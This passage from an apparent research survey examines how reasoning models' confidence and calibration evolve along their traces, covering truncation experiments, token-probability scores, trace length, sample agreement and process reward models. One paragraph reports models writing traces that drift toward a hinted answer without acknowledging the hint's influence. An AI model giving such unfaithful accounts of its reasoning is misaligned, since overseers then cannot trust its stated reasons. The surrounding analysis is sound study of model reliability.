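Tracking the model's confidence in its eventual answer shows when it settles on that answer, but not whether it was calibrated at the point where the trace was cut off, because calibration depends on the accuracy of the answers it would have given there. All of these methods also put the model in an unusual position, because a model trained to think at length seldom has to answer after a tenth of its trace. A forced early answer may therefore understate what the model has already worked out.

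### Better calibration on factual questions

Yoon and colleagues first compared finished traces. In May 2025 they tested six reasoning models against ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. They report that the reasoning model was better calibrated on every metric in 33 of 36 comparisons, and that the ordinary model had the higher AUROC in the other three. Their full results contain a fourth exception, on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.105 and its ordinary counterpart had 0.094. They also list identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, presumably because of a copying error. If we count the fourth exception and leave out one of the duplicate sets, the reasoning model was still better on every metric in 26 of 30 comparisons.

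Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain why reasoning models are better calibrated. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its ordinary counterpart 64%, but GLM-Z1 had the lower expected calibration error, 0.209 against 0.246. If both models were overconfident throughout, GLM-Z1's mean confidence was about 78% and its counterpart's about 89%.

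The size of the reasoning models' advantage depends on how the researcher asks for confidence. In the main experiment, the models chose among ten labelled ranges. When they could state any number instead, the reasoning model had the higher AUROC on NonambigQA in all four pairs, meaning its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. But it had the lower ECE, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, in only one pair.

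Yoon and colleagues cut traces short only on NonambigQA and TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, because accuracy on these stays fairly stable when a trace ends early. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the trace, although Qwen3's ECE showed no significant trend. Ordinary models' calibration mostly showed no trend as they wrote out their reasoning, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written anything.

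Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and had the model answer again from what was left. These are the results on TriviaQA.

| What the model saw | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Trace without the passage assessing its confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Trace without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
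| Trace without detours and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

The first and last rows imply that the model became less confident as its trace got longer. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell from about 85% with no trace to 77% with a full one. On NonambigQA, mean confidence fell from about 82% to 69%, while accuracy rose from 46% to 49%. An ideal reasoner's confidence in its best answer would not fall on average, so the model must have started out too confident and partly corrected this as it reasoned.

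Removing detours and backtracking raised expected calibration error (ECE) the most, to slightly above its level with no trace at all. Yoon and colleagues conclude that calibration improves because the model explores alternatives. However, in their published example, about Denmark's Order of the Elephant, the same edit also removed every "I think" and "not 100% certain". Removing hedges alone raised ECE from 0.042 to 0.109, so lost hedges could account for more than half of the increase.

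The pruned trace is also one-sided, because it keeps only the text that supports the final answer. Anyone who read it without knowing about the pruning would have good reason to be more confident. The experiment is strong evidence that the model bases its stated confidence largely on the text of the trace, but weaker evidence about which reasoning habits make that confidence accurate.

Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three sample traces from a reasoning model. GLM-4's expected calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. But when Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to make reasoning models keep reasoning past their normal stopping point, calibration did not reliably improve further.

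One of their examples follows R1-Distill-Qwen-32B working out which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The model would have given the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point. Its confidence rises when it recalls that Cleisthenes created the council, drops when it considers Pericles, and rises again when it rules Pericles out. These changes follow relevant facts, but its confidence peaks after it writes that it doesn't think it is mixing up any details, which adds no information about Athens.

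### Confidence that also grows in wrong answers

*The Cost of Reasoning* reports a less favourable result for models that take images as well as text. As Qwen3-VL-8B worked through MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, the token probability of its eventual answer rose at almost the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. The researchers conclude that this probability increasingly reflects the model's commitment to the reasoning it has already produced.

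That conclusion needs more support, because even a calibrated model can become more confident in its wrong answers as it thinks, just as it can at a higher effort setting. The rise in confidence is a problem only if it exceeds the gain in accuracy.

Reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MathVista from 63.6% to 70.4%, while the ECE of its token probabilities rose only from 0.214 to 0.224. Its confidence and accuracy therefore seem to have risen by similar amounts. On the same questions, reasoning made InternVL3-9B's calibration clearly worse, raising its ECE from 0.047 to 0.200 while its accuracy slipped from 63.7% to 62.6%.

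Even where average confidence held up, token probabilities became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The prediction rejection ratio measures this separation, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On MathVista, it fell from 0.432 to 0.219 when Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned, and it was 0.011 for the version trained to reason.

To find the cause, they took 3,900 traces from general-knowledge questions about images, choosing traces that mentioned the model's answer before the model gave it. They replaced every mention with a blank and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model achieved without reasoning. Blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Removing the mentions of the answer therefore restored most of the lost information on these questions.

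The same edit helped much less on MathVista, where it raised the ratio from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. A mathematical trace can determine its answer without stating it, and blanking out a number can also break the calculation.

In an extreme version of the experiment, the model reasoned and answered several times in one conversation, with all its earlier answers visible. After a single round, the probability of its answer was close to 1. According to the researchers, the model was becoming more likely to repeat itself, not more accurate.

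Longer traces had lower token probabilities, even when the researchers controlled for whether the answer was right. Mentioning the answer more often raised the probability, so a long trace that wavers can end with less confidence than a short one that states its conclusion three times. When the researchers instead asked the models whether their answers were correct, the probability of "yes" did not rise systematically with reasoning.

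### Early differences and late convergence

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues found that confidence differs most clearly between right and wrong traces early on. They tested several open reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Traces that ended in right answers usually reached high confidence early and stayed there. In traces that ended in wrong answers, confidence fluctuated but rose on average, so the two groups were hard to tell apart late in the trace. Right traces averaged about 12,000 tokens and wrong ones more than 25,000.

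This convergence may arise partly because correct traces on easy problems end early, so the correct traces that remain at late steps come mostly from hard problems, where confidence is lower.

Their stopping rule provides a further test. It ends a trace if confidence is high enough, or if too many steps look unstable. With $c_i$ as the confidence at step $i$, a step counts as unstable when

$$2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55 .$$

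The left side is the current confidence plus its latest change. A confidence of 0.7 counts as unstable if it just fell from 0.9 (the sum is 0.5), but not if it just rose from 0.6 (the sum is 0.8). For a given accuracy, the rule saved the most computation when it gave extra weight to early instability and the least when it gave extra weight to late instability. This supports the view that early confidence is more informative.

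Instability does not prove that an answer is wrong, however. In one published trace, on a problem about a four-digit number, the model returned to the candidate 5694 more than 230 times until it ran out of tokens. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues rightly present this as unproductive looping, but 5694 is the correct value of that number. The problem asks for the sum of the quotient and remainder when the number is divided by 1,000, so the model only had to add 5 and 694 to get the right answer, 699.

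They also compared their rule with an older one that stops reasoning as soon as confidence in the forced answer passes a fixed high threshold. The comparison gives some of the best evidence that confidence in the middle of a trace can be premature. On GPQA-Diamond, the older rule cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 65.2% to 56.0%, so in at least 9% of traces the model was highly confident in a wrong answer that it would have corrected if it had kept going. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the older rule lowered accuracy by only half a point.

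### Whether the trace changes the answer

A rise in confidence means little if the model's answer was fixed before the trace began and the trace only justifies it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the answers that eight models gave before and after reasoning, mostly on common-sense and other questions where reasoning was already known to help little.

Models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary models and 24% for models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. When the models trained with reinforcement learning changed their answer, they were more likely than the ordinary models to reach the right one.

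The confidence curves fit these figures. For ordinary models, and often for Qwen3-32B, the probability of the final answer stayed nearly flat, rising only slightly. For the imitation-trained models, it stayed low for most of the trace and jumped near the end, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues interpret the late jump as a sign that these models needed the whole trace to reach their answer. But the last step often states the conclusion, and a model that has just written "so the answer is B" will give B a high probability regardless of how it reached that answer. The method may also partly explain the 65%, since these models had learned always to reason first and may do badly when forced to answer immediately.

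A flat confidence curve does not prove that the trace only justifies an answer the model had already settled on, because the model may have considered an alternative, rejected it and returned to its first answer, as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did with Pericles. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to the prompts, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. Some imitation-trained models wrote traces that moved them step by step towards the suggested option without acknowledging the hint's influence. A trace can therefore raise a model's confidence in an answer while leaving out the real reason the model chose it.

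### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

Asking a model for its confidence avoids the worst of the inflation in token probabilities, but the reply may reflect more than how likely the answer is to be correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence, without telling them what would come next. The models then saw their answer again, along with their trace if they were reasoning models, and chose whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know".

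Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. For four reasoning models on four benchmarks, it was higher for the choice in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs.

Some difference of this kind is inevitable. A calibrated reasoner might be 90% sure of half its answers and 60% sure of the rest, and withhold every answer in the 60% group. Its confidence would perfectly predict which answers it withholds, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness would be only 0.70, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and many of the 60% answers are right.

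Kumaran recognised this problem and ran a stricter test on models that answered without reasoning. In these models, the answer's token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than guessing, at 0.49. Part of these models' stated confidence is therefore a tendency to keep an answer, whether or not it is right.

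The case is weaker for reasoning models. After a trace, token probability is a poor measure of the evidence for an answer, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two. The trace could also link confidence with commitment, because a persuasive trace will raise both if the model reads it when rating its confidence and when choosing whether to commit. Kumaran did not cut traces, so the experiment can't show when in a trace the readiness to commit develops.

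### How an early guess can support itself

Several of these findings fit one proposed mechanism. Early in a trace, the model favors some answer. It generates every later token from the text so far, so later passages tend to agree with that answer. When the model then estimates its confidence, it treats the agreement as evidence, although the early guess produced much of it.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* turns this idea into a formal model called hypothesis lock-in. The language model first draws a guess, $h_0$, and then writes tokens $R_1, R_2, \dots$ that depend on the guess and on all the tokens before them. The share of tokens that support the guess after $t$ tokens is

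$$\mathcal{C}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbf{1}[R_i \text{ supports } h_0],$$

and the model's confidence rises with this share. The answer is always $h_0$, so accuracy depends only on how often the first guess is right.

For example, suppose the model's first guess is right 60% of the time and its confidence equals the share of tokens that support that guess. If the share is 60% after a short trace and 90% after a long one, the model goes from perfectly calibrated to overconfident by 30 percentage points.

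This result depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the guess influences later tokens more than earlier ones, making them more likely to support it. If every token had the same 80% chance of supporting the guess, the average share of supporting tokens would be 80% at any length, and confidence would not drift.

The other assumption is that the model never revises its guess. Many real models do, as the paper acknowledges and as the changed answers in the experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues and the recoveries on GPQA-Diamond show. In the example, if the long trace corrected half of the wrong guesses and changed none of the right ones, accuracy would rise to 80% and the gap would be 10 points. If it corrected three-quarters of them, accuracy would be 90% and the rise in confidence would be fully justified. A more realistic version would allow revision but make it less likely as supporting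 text builds up.

The paper also proposes that expected calibration error (ECE) first falls and then rises as the reasoning budget grows. Lock-in alone can produce that curve only if the model starts out underconfident, because when accuracy is fixed, rising confidence makes an overconfident model's calibration worse.

The paper's own test used 47 questions with built-in traps, such as one about a frog that climbs three metres each day and slides back two each night. Only Llama-3.1-8B answered them at all four levels of reasoning. In the table below, mean confidence equals accuracy plus the gap.

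| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap (points) | Mean confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 24.9 | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 33.6 | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 24.5 | 98.4% | 0.015 |

The reported ECE falls from 0.104 to 0.015 as reasoning grows from brief to extensive, the opposite of the predicted drift, but these figures cannot be right. ECE averages the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy, so it can never be smaller than the overconfidence gap, yet the reported ECE is 0.015 where the gap is 0.245.

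The accuracy figures and the gap between confidence and accuracy are easier to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B was almost certain of its answers from the start, so its confidence had little room to rise. Extensive reasoning added 3 points of confidence and 28 points of accuracy, which halved the gap. These figures are still rough, because only 42% of the responses collected for the paper contained a usable answer and confidence figure. The researchers had to discard replies such as "moderately confident", so the sample probably contains too few hedged answers. The test therefore provides no real support for lock-in. The experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* that blanked out answers provides better evidence for it.

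### Which rises are warranted

Whether a supportive passage justifies more confidence depends on how likely the model would have been to write it if the answer were wrong. In terms of odds,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{passage} \mid \text{answer right})}{P(\text{passage} \mid \text{answer wrong})}.$$

Suppose a model is rightly 60% confident in an answer, then writes that it has checked the answer and found it correct. How confident it should then be depends on how reliable the check is.

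| Chance of passing if right | Chance of passing if wrong | Justified confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 82% |
| 90% | 70% | 66% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% |

The first row might describe a calculation by a different method, and the second a rereading that tends to miss the original mistake. The last row describes a passage that restates the conclusion. If a model treats three restatements as three independent checks of the kind in the first row, its confidence rises from 60% to about 98%, while its accuracy stays at 60%. Early commitment makes a model's later reasoning more like the last row, because the model becomes likely to write supportive text whether or not its answer is correct. Some training methods penalise premature confidence partly for this reason.

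Detours can be valuable for the same reason. When a trace seriously considers Pericles and rejects him, the rejection is evidence for Cleisthenes, because the reasoning could have favored Pericles instead. Agreement within a trace is weaker evidence if the trace never considers an alternative.

Long deductions are especially vulnerable to unwarranted confidence. If the third of twenty steps is wrong, the next seventeen can still follow from it, so their consistency is almost no evidence that the third is right. A model that bases its confidence on the trace's coherence may become more confident with every valid step, even though each step is another chance of error. The experiments with cut traces do not test this directly. Yoon and colleagues used factual questions that need little deduction, and Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues used harder problems but did not control the number of steps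 the problems required.

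## What token probabilities and repeated samples reveal

A model's token probabilities give its confidence at each point in a reasoning trace, so a score built from them could in principle account for errors that accumulate over many steps. Most such scores don't, because of how they combine the probabilities. Repeated sampling is another way to account for these errors, since the model can go wrong at any step of each new trace.

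### Different scores for the same trace

Suppose each step of a problem takes ten tokens. One token, such as a digit, determines whether the step is correct, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.95. Another is a choice between two equally good wordings, such as "so" and "thus", with a probability of 0.5 each. The other eight each have a probability of 1. The model never corrects its errors, so one wrong step makes the answer wrong. After the trace, it gives the answer token a probability of 0.999. The table shows the scores of an error-free trace on a five-step problem and a twenty-step one.

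| | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole trace | 0.024 | 0.0000003 |
| Geometric mean per token | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Product over the decisive tokens | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy on such problems | 77% | 36% |

The probability of the whole trace falls much faster than accuracy, because it halves at every choice of wording. It falls whether or not the answer is right. A five-step trace with one wrong digit has a probability of about 0.0013, 3,700 times that of the correct twenty-step trace.

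Averaging per token removes this fall, but it also removes the effect of compounding errors. Each step multiplies the probability of the trace by 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and adds ten tokens, so the geometric mean after $n$ steps is

$$(0.475^{\,n})^{1/(10n)} = 0.475^{1/10} \approx 0.93,$$

and $n$ cancels out. The probability of the answer token doesn't fall either, since the trace already contains the conclusion.

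*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores on nine open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probability of the whole response had an ECE of 0.500, as any score would if it were close to zero for every answer and half the answers were right. Its AUROC was still 0.790, because wrong responses tended to be longer and so had lower probabilities. The average per token had an AUROC of 0.690 and an ECE of 0.415. The probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.739 and an ECE of 0.437.

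A high answer probability after a long trace might even suggest that the answer is wrong. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. For Qwen3-8B, the answer's log probability had a positive weight with thinking mode off and a negative weight with it on. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes. Althoubi interprets the probability in thinking mode as reflecting how firmly the trace has committed to an answer. But a negative weight doesn't mean that a high probability predicts errors by itself, since the other five signals may already contain the useful part of that signal.

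In the example, the only score that matches accuracy is the product over the decisive tokens. Another way to get the same number is to add up the probabilities of all the traces that lead to the right answer. The twenty-step trace has $2^{20}$ equally good wordings, about a million, and their probabilities add up to 0.36. In general, the probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ is

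$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid r, q),$$

where $r$ runs over all possible traces. There are far too many to list, so researchers have to approximate the sum, either by picking out the tokens that matter or by sampling.

### Picking out the tokens that matter

Li and colleagues find important tokens through the model's attention weights, which measure how much each earlier token contributes to computing the next one. Their method, UQAC, starts at the answer, selects up to three tokens that contributed most to it, and repeats the search from those tokens until it reaches the question. It keeps at most ten of the selected tokens, favouring those whose output scores are most similar to the answer's, and multiplies their probabilities by that of the answer. The full version also adds the probabilities of variants of the chain, each with one token replaced by a plausible alternative.

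On MATH, the full version had an ECE of 0.258, compared with 0.437 for the answer tokens alone, but its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.695. Much of the gain in calibration comes from the ten-token limit. Without the limit, the product shrank towards zero as chains got longer, and the ECE was 0.428.

The same limit prevents the score from tracking how errors compound on deep problems. Ten decisive tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, whether the problem has ten steps or a hundred. The test could not have revealed this because half the answers were right by design, so a score of 50% for every answer would have had an expected calibration error of zero.

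In *CoT-UQ* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025), the model itself lists the keywords in each reasoning step and rates each one's importance to the answer from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the keywords' probabilities, weighted by these ratings. For Llama 3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this score had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for a plain average of token probabilities. Because the score is still an average, a chain of twenty equally risky steps scores the same as a chain of five such steps.

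### The weakest passage of a trace

An average over a whole trace can hide one very uncertain passage. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore proposed DeepConf, a method that can score a trace by its least confident stretch. It starts from the probabilities $P_i(1), \dots, P_i(k)$ of the $k$ likeliest tokens at position $i$ and computes

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j).$$

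This number is high when the model is sure, because one token then has nearly all the probability and the others have probabilities so small that their logarithms are large and negative. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.001 give about 3.5, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8. DeepConf averages $C_i$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average in the trace.

The score is used to choose among many traces for the same question. DeepConf can drop low-scoring traces before a majority vote, or stop a trace as soon as its confidence falls below a threshold. With DeepSeek-8B on four mathematics competitions, voting among only the top tenth of traces beat the best ordinary majority vote by 5.3 points on average. But filtering can also lower accuracy, which fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on one competition when Fu, Wang and colleagues kept the top tenth of GPT-OSS-120B's traces by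 confidence over the last 2,048 tokens. They attribute such losses to traces in which the model was highly confident but wrong.

The minimum confidence score measures only the weakest stretch of a trace, so it does not multiply the risks of separate steps. If every step is equally uncertain, a twenty-step trace should score about the same as a five-step one. In practice, the score tends to fall as traces get longer, but an audit from October 2026 suggests that this has little to do with the model's chance of error.

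In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 16 reasoning traces for each of 500 problems. Mallappa compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems couldn't affect the comparison. In another test, Mallappa removed the part of the confidence score that trace length could predict.

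| AUROC within a problem | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking traces by length alone worked better than the confidence score on MATH500 and about equally well on GSM8K. With the influence of length removed, the score did no better than guessing on either benchmark.

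The minimum tends to fall with length because a longer chain gives confidence more time to drift, just as the coldest week of a year is usually colder than the coldest week of a single month, even in a stable climate. Averaging over a window doesn't prevent this, because token confidence drifts slowly, over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a moving average preserves slow drifts. If neighbouring values were independent, the average of 2,048 of them would vary only about 1/45 as much as a single value ($\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$), so its minimum would hardly change with length.

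Mallappa tested this explanation within single traces. On MATH500, the lowest window average of confidence was 0.74 lower over the first 6,144 tokens of a trace than over the first 2,048. After Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which removes the drift, the drop was 0.15. In a random series with the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations, it was 1.10. Drift alone can therefore produce the whole drop, even if the reasoning does not get worse.

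The audit covers one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. The window was longer than 44% of the answered MATH500 traces and 75% of the GSM8K ones, so for those traces the "lowest" average was the average of the whole trace. Fu, Wang and colleagues used larger models on harder problems, where the score may be more informative.

Another October 2026 study suggests that token confidence helps predict whether an answer is correct even after accounting for trace length. Braun and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small on four benchmarks. When they compared only traces of similar length, the average AUROC of trace length fell from 0.686 to 0.524, while that of DeepConf, which uses token confidence, fell only from 0.678 to 0.660. However, they compared traces from different problems, so low token confidence might identify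 hard questions without showing which of two traces for the same question is wrong, as DeepConf needs it to.

The full sequence of token confidences contains more information than its minimum. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network to predict correctness from this sequence alone, mostly with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Mallappa used. The network separated right traces from wrong ones better than the average confidence over the end of the trace did. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarises each trace by features such as the slope of its uncertainty. These features predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807. Token uncertainty fell along both right and wrong traces, so a fall alone does not indicate that the reasoning is going well.

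### Trace length as a signal

Because trace length predicts errors well, it can serve as a confidence score without token probabilities. Devic, Peale and colleagues tested this in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025), using ten datasets and six reasoning models, all built on versions of Qwen2.5. Treating shorter traces as more confident gave an average AUROC within 2 to 3 points of that of stated confidence. Stated confidence also tends to be lower after longer traces, but the two signals are only loosely related, and adding them together worked better than either alone in 110 of 120 comparisons using the larger models.

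Long traces might predict errors only because hard questions produce them. To check this, Devic and colleagues gave OpenThinker2-32B 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Among problems with the same rating, including the hardest, trace length still predicted errors better than chance. This check is fairly weak because problems with the same rating can differ a lot in difficulty, and the problems GPT-4o rates as hard may not be the ones that are hard for OpenThinker2.

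Comparing several attempts at the same problem is a stronger test. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports ten attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems. On problems with both right and wrong attempts, the wrong ones were on average 5,541 tokens longer for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens longer for a 7-billion-parameter one. Mallappa's AUROC of 0.715 also comes from traces for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't be the whole explanation.

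Devic and colleagues also tested whether a common training algorithm, GRPO, caused the link. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the length of the response, which encourages longer wrong responses. They trained a small model once with GRPO and once with a variant that lacks this flaw. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with the variant.

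Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training, but Althoubi disputes this. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four models that answered without special reasoning. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest figure. Althoubi attributes the different findings to Devic and colleagues' use of mostly factual and multiple-choice questions, on which the responses of models without reasoning training hardly vary in length.

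Words such as "maybe" and "wait" seem to be part of the reason that a reasoning chain's length predicts errors. Devic and colleagues found that the model's next-token probabilities are often spread widely at these points, and that counting such words predicts errors about as well as length does. But the word count and length may provide nearly the same information. When Althoubi removed the influence of length from a count of hedging words, the count's AUROC for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 fell from 0.807 to 0.474.

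Length can rank answers, but it is not a probability. Turning it into one would require data on how often traces of each length are right, and the result might not carry over to other tasks. In Althoubi's tests, the AUROC of length was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on other benchmarks than on MATH-500. A trace can also be long because the problem has many steps or because the model got lost, and length alone doesn't show which. In the experiment with rated problems, correct traces also got longer as difficulty increased.

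### Agreement between complete traces

The share of repeated samples that end in answer $a$ estimates $P(a \mid q)$ directly, which avoids the problem of combining token probabilities. Each reasoning trace starts from the question, so an error at any step can change the answer and lower the agreement among samples.

In the example with the decisive digits, about 77% of traces would reach the right answer on five-step problems and 36% on twenty-step ones. If the wrong answers are all different, agreement would fall exactly as fast as the accuracy of a single trace. But the most common answer deserves more confidence than its share of the traces. On the twenty-step problems, a vote among many traces would almost always pick the right answer, so 36% confidence in that answer would be far too low.

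Li and colleagues found that agreement among just five samples had the best AUROC on MATH, at 0.795, and the lowest ECE, at 0.158. This supports the idea that sampling measures uncertainty that the probabilities of the answer tokens don't reflect.

Semantic entropy extends agreement to answers in free text. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Abuja" and "The capital is Abuja" count as the same, and measures how widely the samples spread over the groups:

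$$H = -\sum_{g} p_g \log p_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of samples in group $g$. Ten matching answers give zero. If six answers mean Abuja, three Lagos and one Accra, the entropy is about 0.90. Braun and colleagues found that semantic entropy lost little when they compared traces of similar length, falling from an AUROC of 0.678 to 0.660, the same as DeepConf.

Prefix consistency is a test that takes less compute because it reruns only part of a trace. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) kept the first 75% of each trace, had the model write a new ending, and checked whether it reached the same answer. On a set of hard science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated its original answer 66% of the time when that answer was right and 22% when it was wrong. Right answers were repeated more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model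 and benchmark, by 7 to 60 percentage points. In 15 of the 20, prefix consistency separated right traces from wrong ones for the same problem better than any other signal they tested, including DeepConf.

The test can register errors from any part of the trace, because the model may detect an earlier mistake while generating a new ending, but it is less sensitive to early errors. In the twenty-step example, 84% of failed traces have their first error in the fifteen steps that are kept. Unless the model detects that error, the new ending will build on it and may well reach the same wrong answer, whereas a completely new trace would not start from the mistake.

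### The same error in every sample

Semantic entropy and prefix consistency, like agreement, cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time, such as misreading a rule in the question. Althoubi, Tan and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen samples per question and found that semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88. For errors that appeared in every sample, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

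Longer reasoning may make such errors a larger share of the total. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on and off, taking eight samples for each problem, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this chance is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

With five wrong samples, four of them identical, it is 12/20, or 0.6.

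On MATH-500, thinking raised the chance of a match from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. The two modes fail on different problems, which could have distorted the comparison, so Althoubi repeated it using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The chance of a match still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

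One plausible explanation is that longer reasoning corrects random slips but not misunderstandings. Suppose a model misreads 10% of problems in the same way every time and makes only random slips on the rest. If longer reasoning corrects every slip, accuracy rises to 90%, but agreement among repeated samples rises to 100% on every problem. Agreement then exceeds accuracy by 10 percentage points on average and no longer helps identify which answers are wrong.

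The benefit of fewer errors can still outweigh this. Across the ten comparisons, thinking reduced the average share of problems on which more than half the samples were wrong from 37% to 14%. Agreement also remained a good guide to correctness. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.92 with thinking on and 0.95 with it off.

Agreement across samples therefore reflects compounding errors only to the extent that those errors vary between traces. Catching an error that recurs in every trace requires a check that isn't prone to the same error, such as a different model or a verifier trained to judge individual steps.

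## Scoring each step and combining the scores

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers mostly use the scores to choose among candidate solutions. If the scores are probabilities, developers can also combine them to get the chance that a solution is right, but how to combine them depends on what each score is the probability of.

### Two meanings of a step score

A score of 0.97 can mean either that the step has a 97% chance of being correct or that the language model has a 97% chance of reaching the right final answer from that point. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name "process reward model" for a verifier that judges whether a step is correct, and calls one that predicts whether the final answer will be right a "value model". Many other papers call both process reward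 models.

Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, each with a 0.97 chance of being right if the earlier ones are, and any error makes the final answer wrong. The verifier's scores reflect these rates but don't distinguish right steps from wrong ones. If it scores each step's correctness, every score is 0.97, and their product is 0.54, which equals the accuracy. If it scores the chance of eventual success, every score is 0.54, because each already accounts for the risk of error across all twenty steps. The last score alone is then the right estimate, since multiplying the scores would count the same risk twenty times and give about 1 in 200,000.

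The last score is also the right one to use with a verifier that can identify correct steps. Over the course of a correct solution, the verifier's estimate of eventual success rises from 0.56 after the first step to 1 after the last. Taking the minimum of these scores would give the solution 0.56, and multiplying them would give it 0.003, even though the verifier's final estimate is 1.

The training labels largely determine what a score means. Human annotators or language models label each step as right or wrong. A cheaper method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model complete the solution several times from a given step and records how often it reaches the right answer. This measures eventual success, and a model can succeed after a wrong step or fail after a right one.

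Experiments on choosing among solutions agree with the arithmetic. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that the last step's score works poorly for verifiers trained on human labels and much better for those trained on Monte Carlo labels. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) found that the product and the minimum do badly with Monte Carlo labels. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

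Some scores measure neither the chance that a step is correct nor the chance that the model will succeed from it. In one version of their training, Zhang and colleagues counted a step as correct if any of eight completions succeeded. Under that rule, a step gets a positive label 57% of the time even if the model succeeds from it only 10% of the time. A verifier that learned these labels perfectly would greatly overstate the chance of success.

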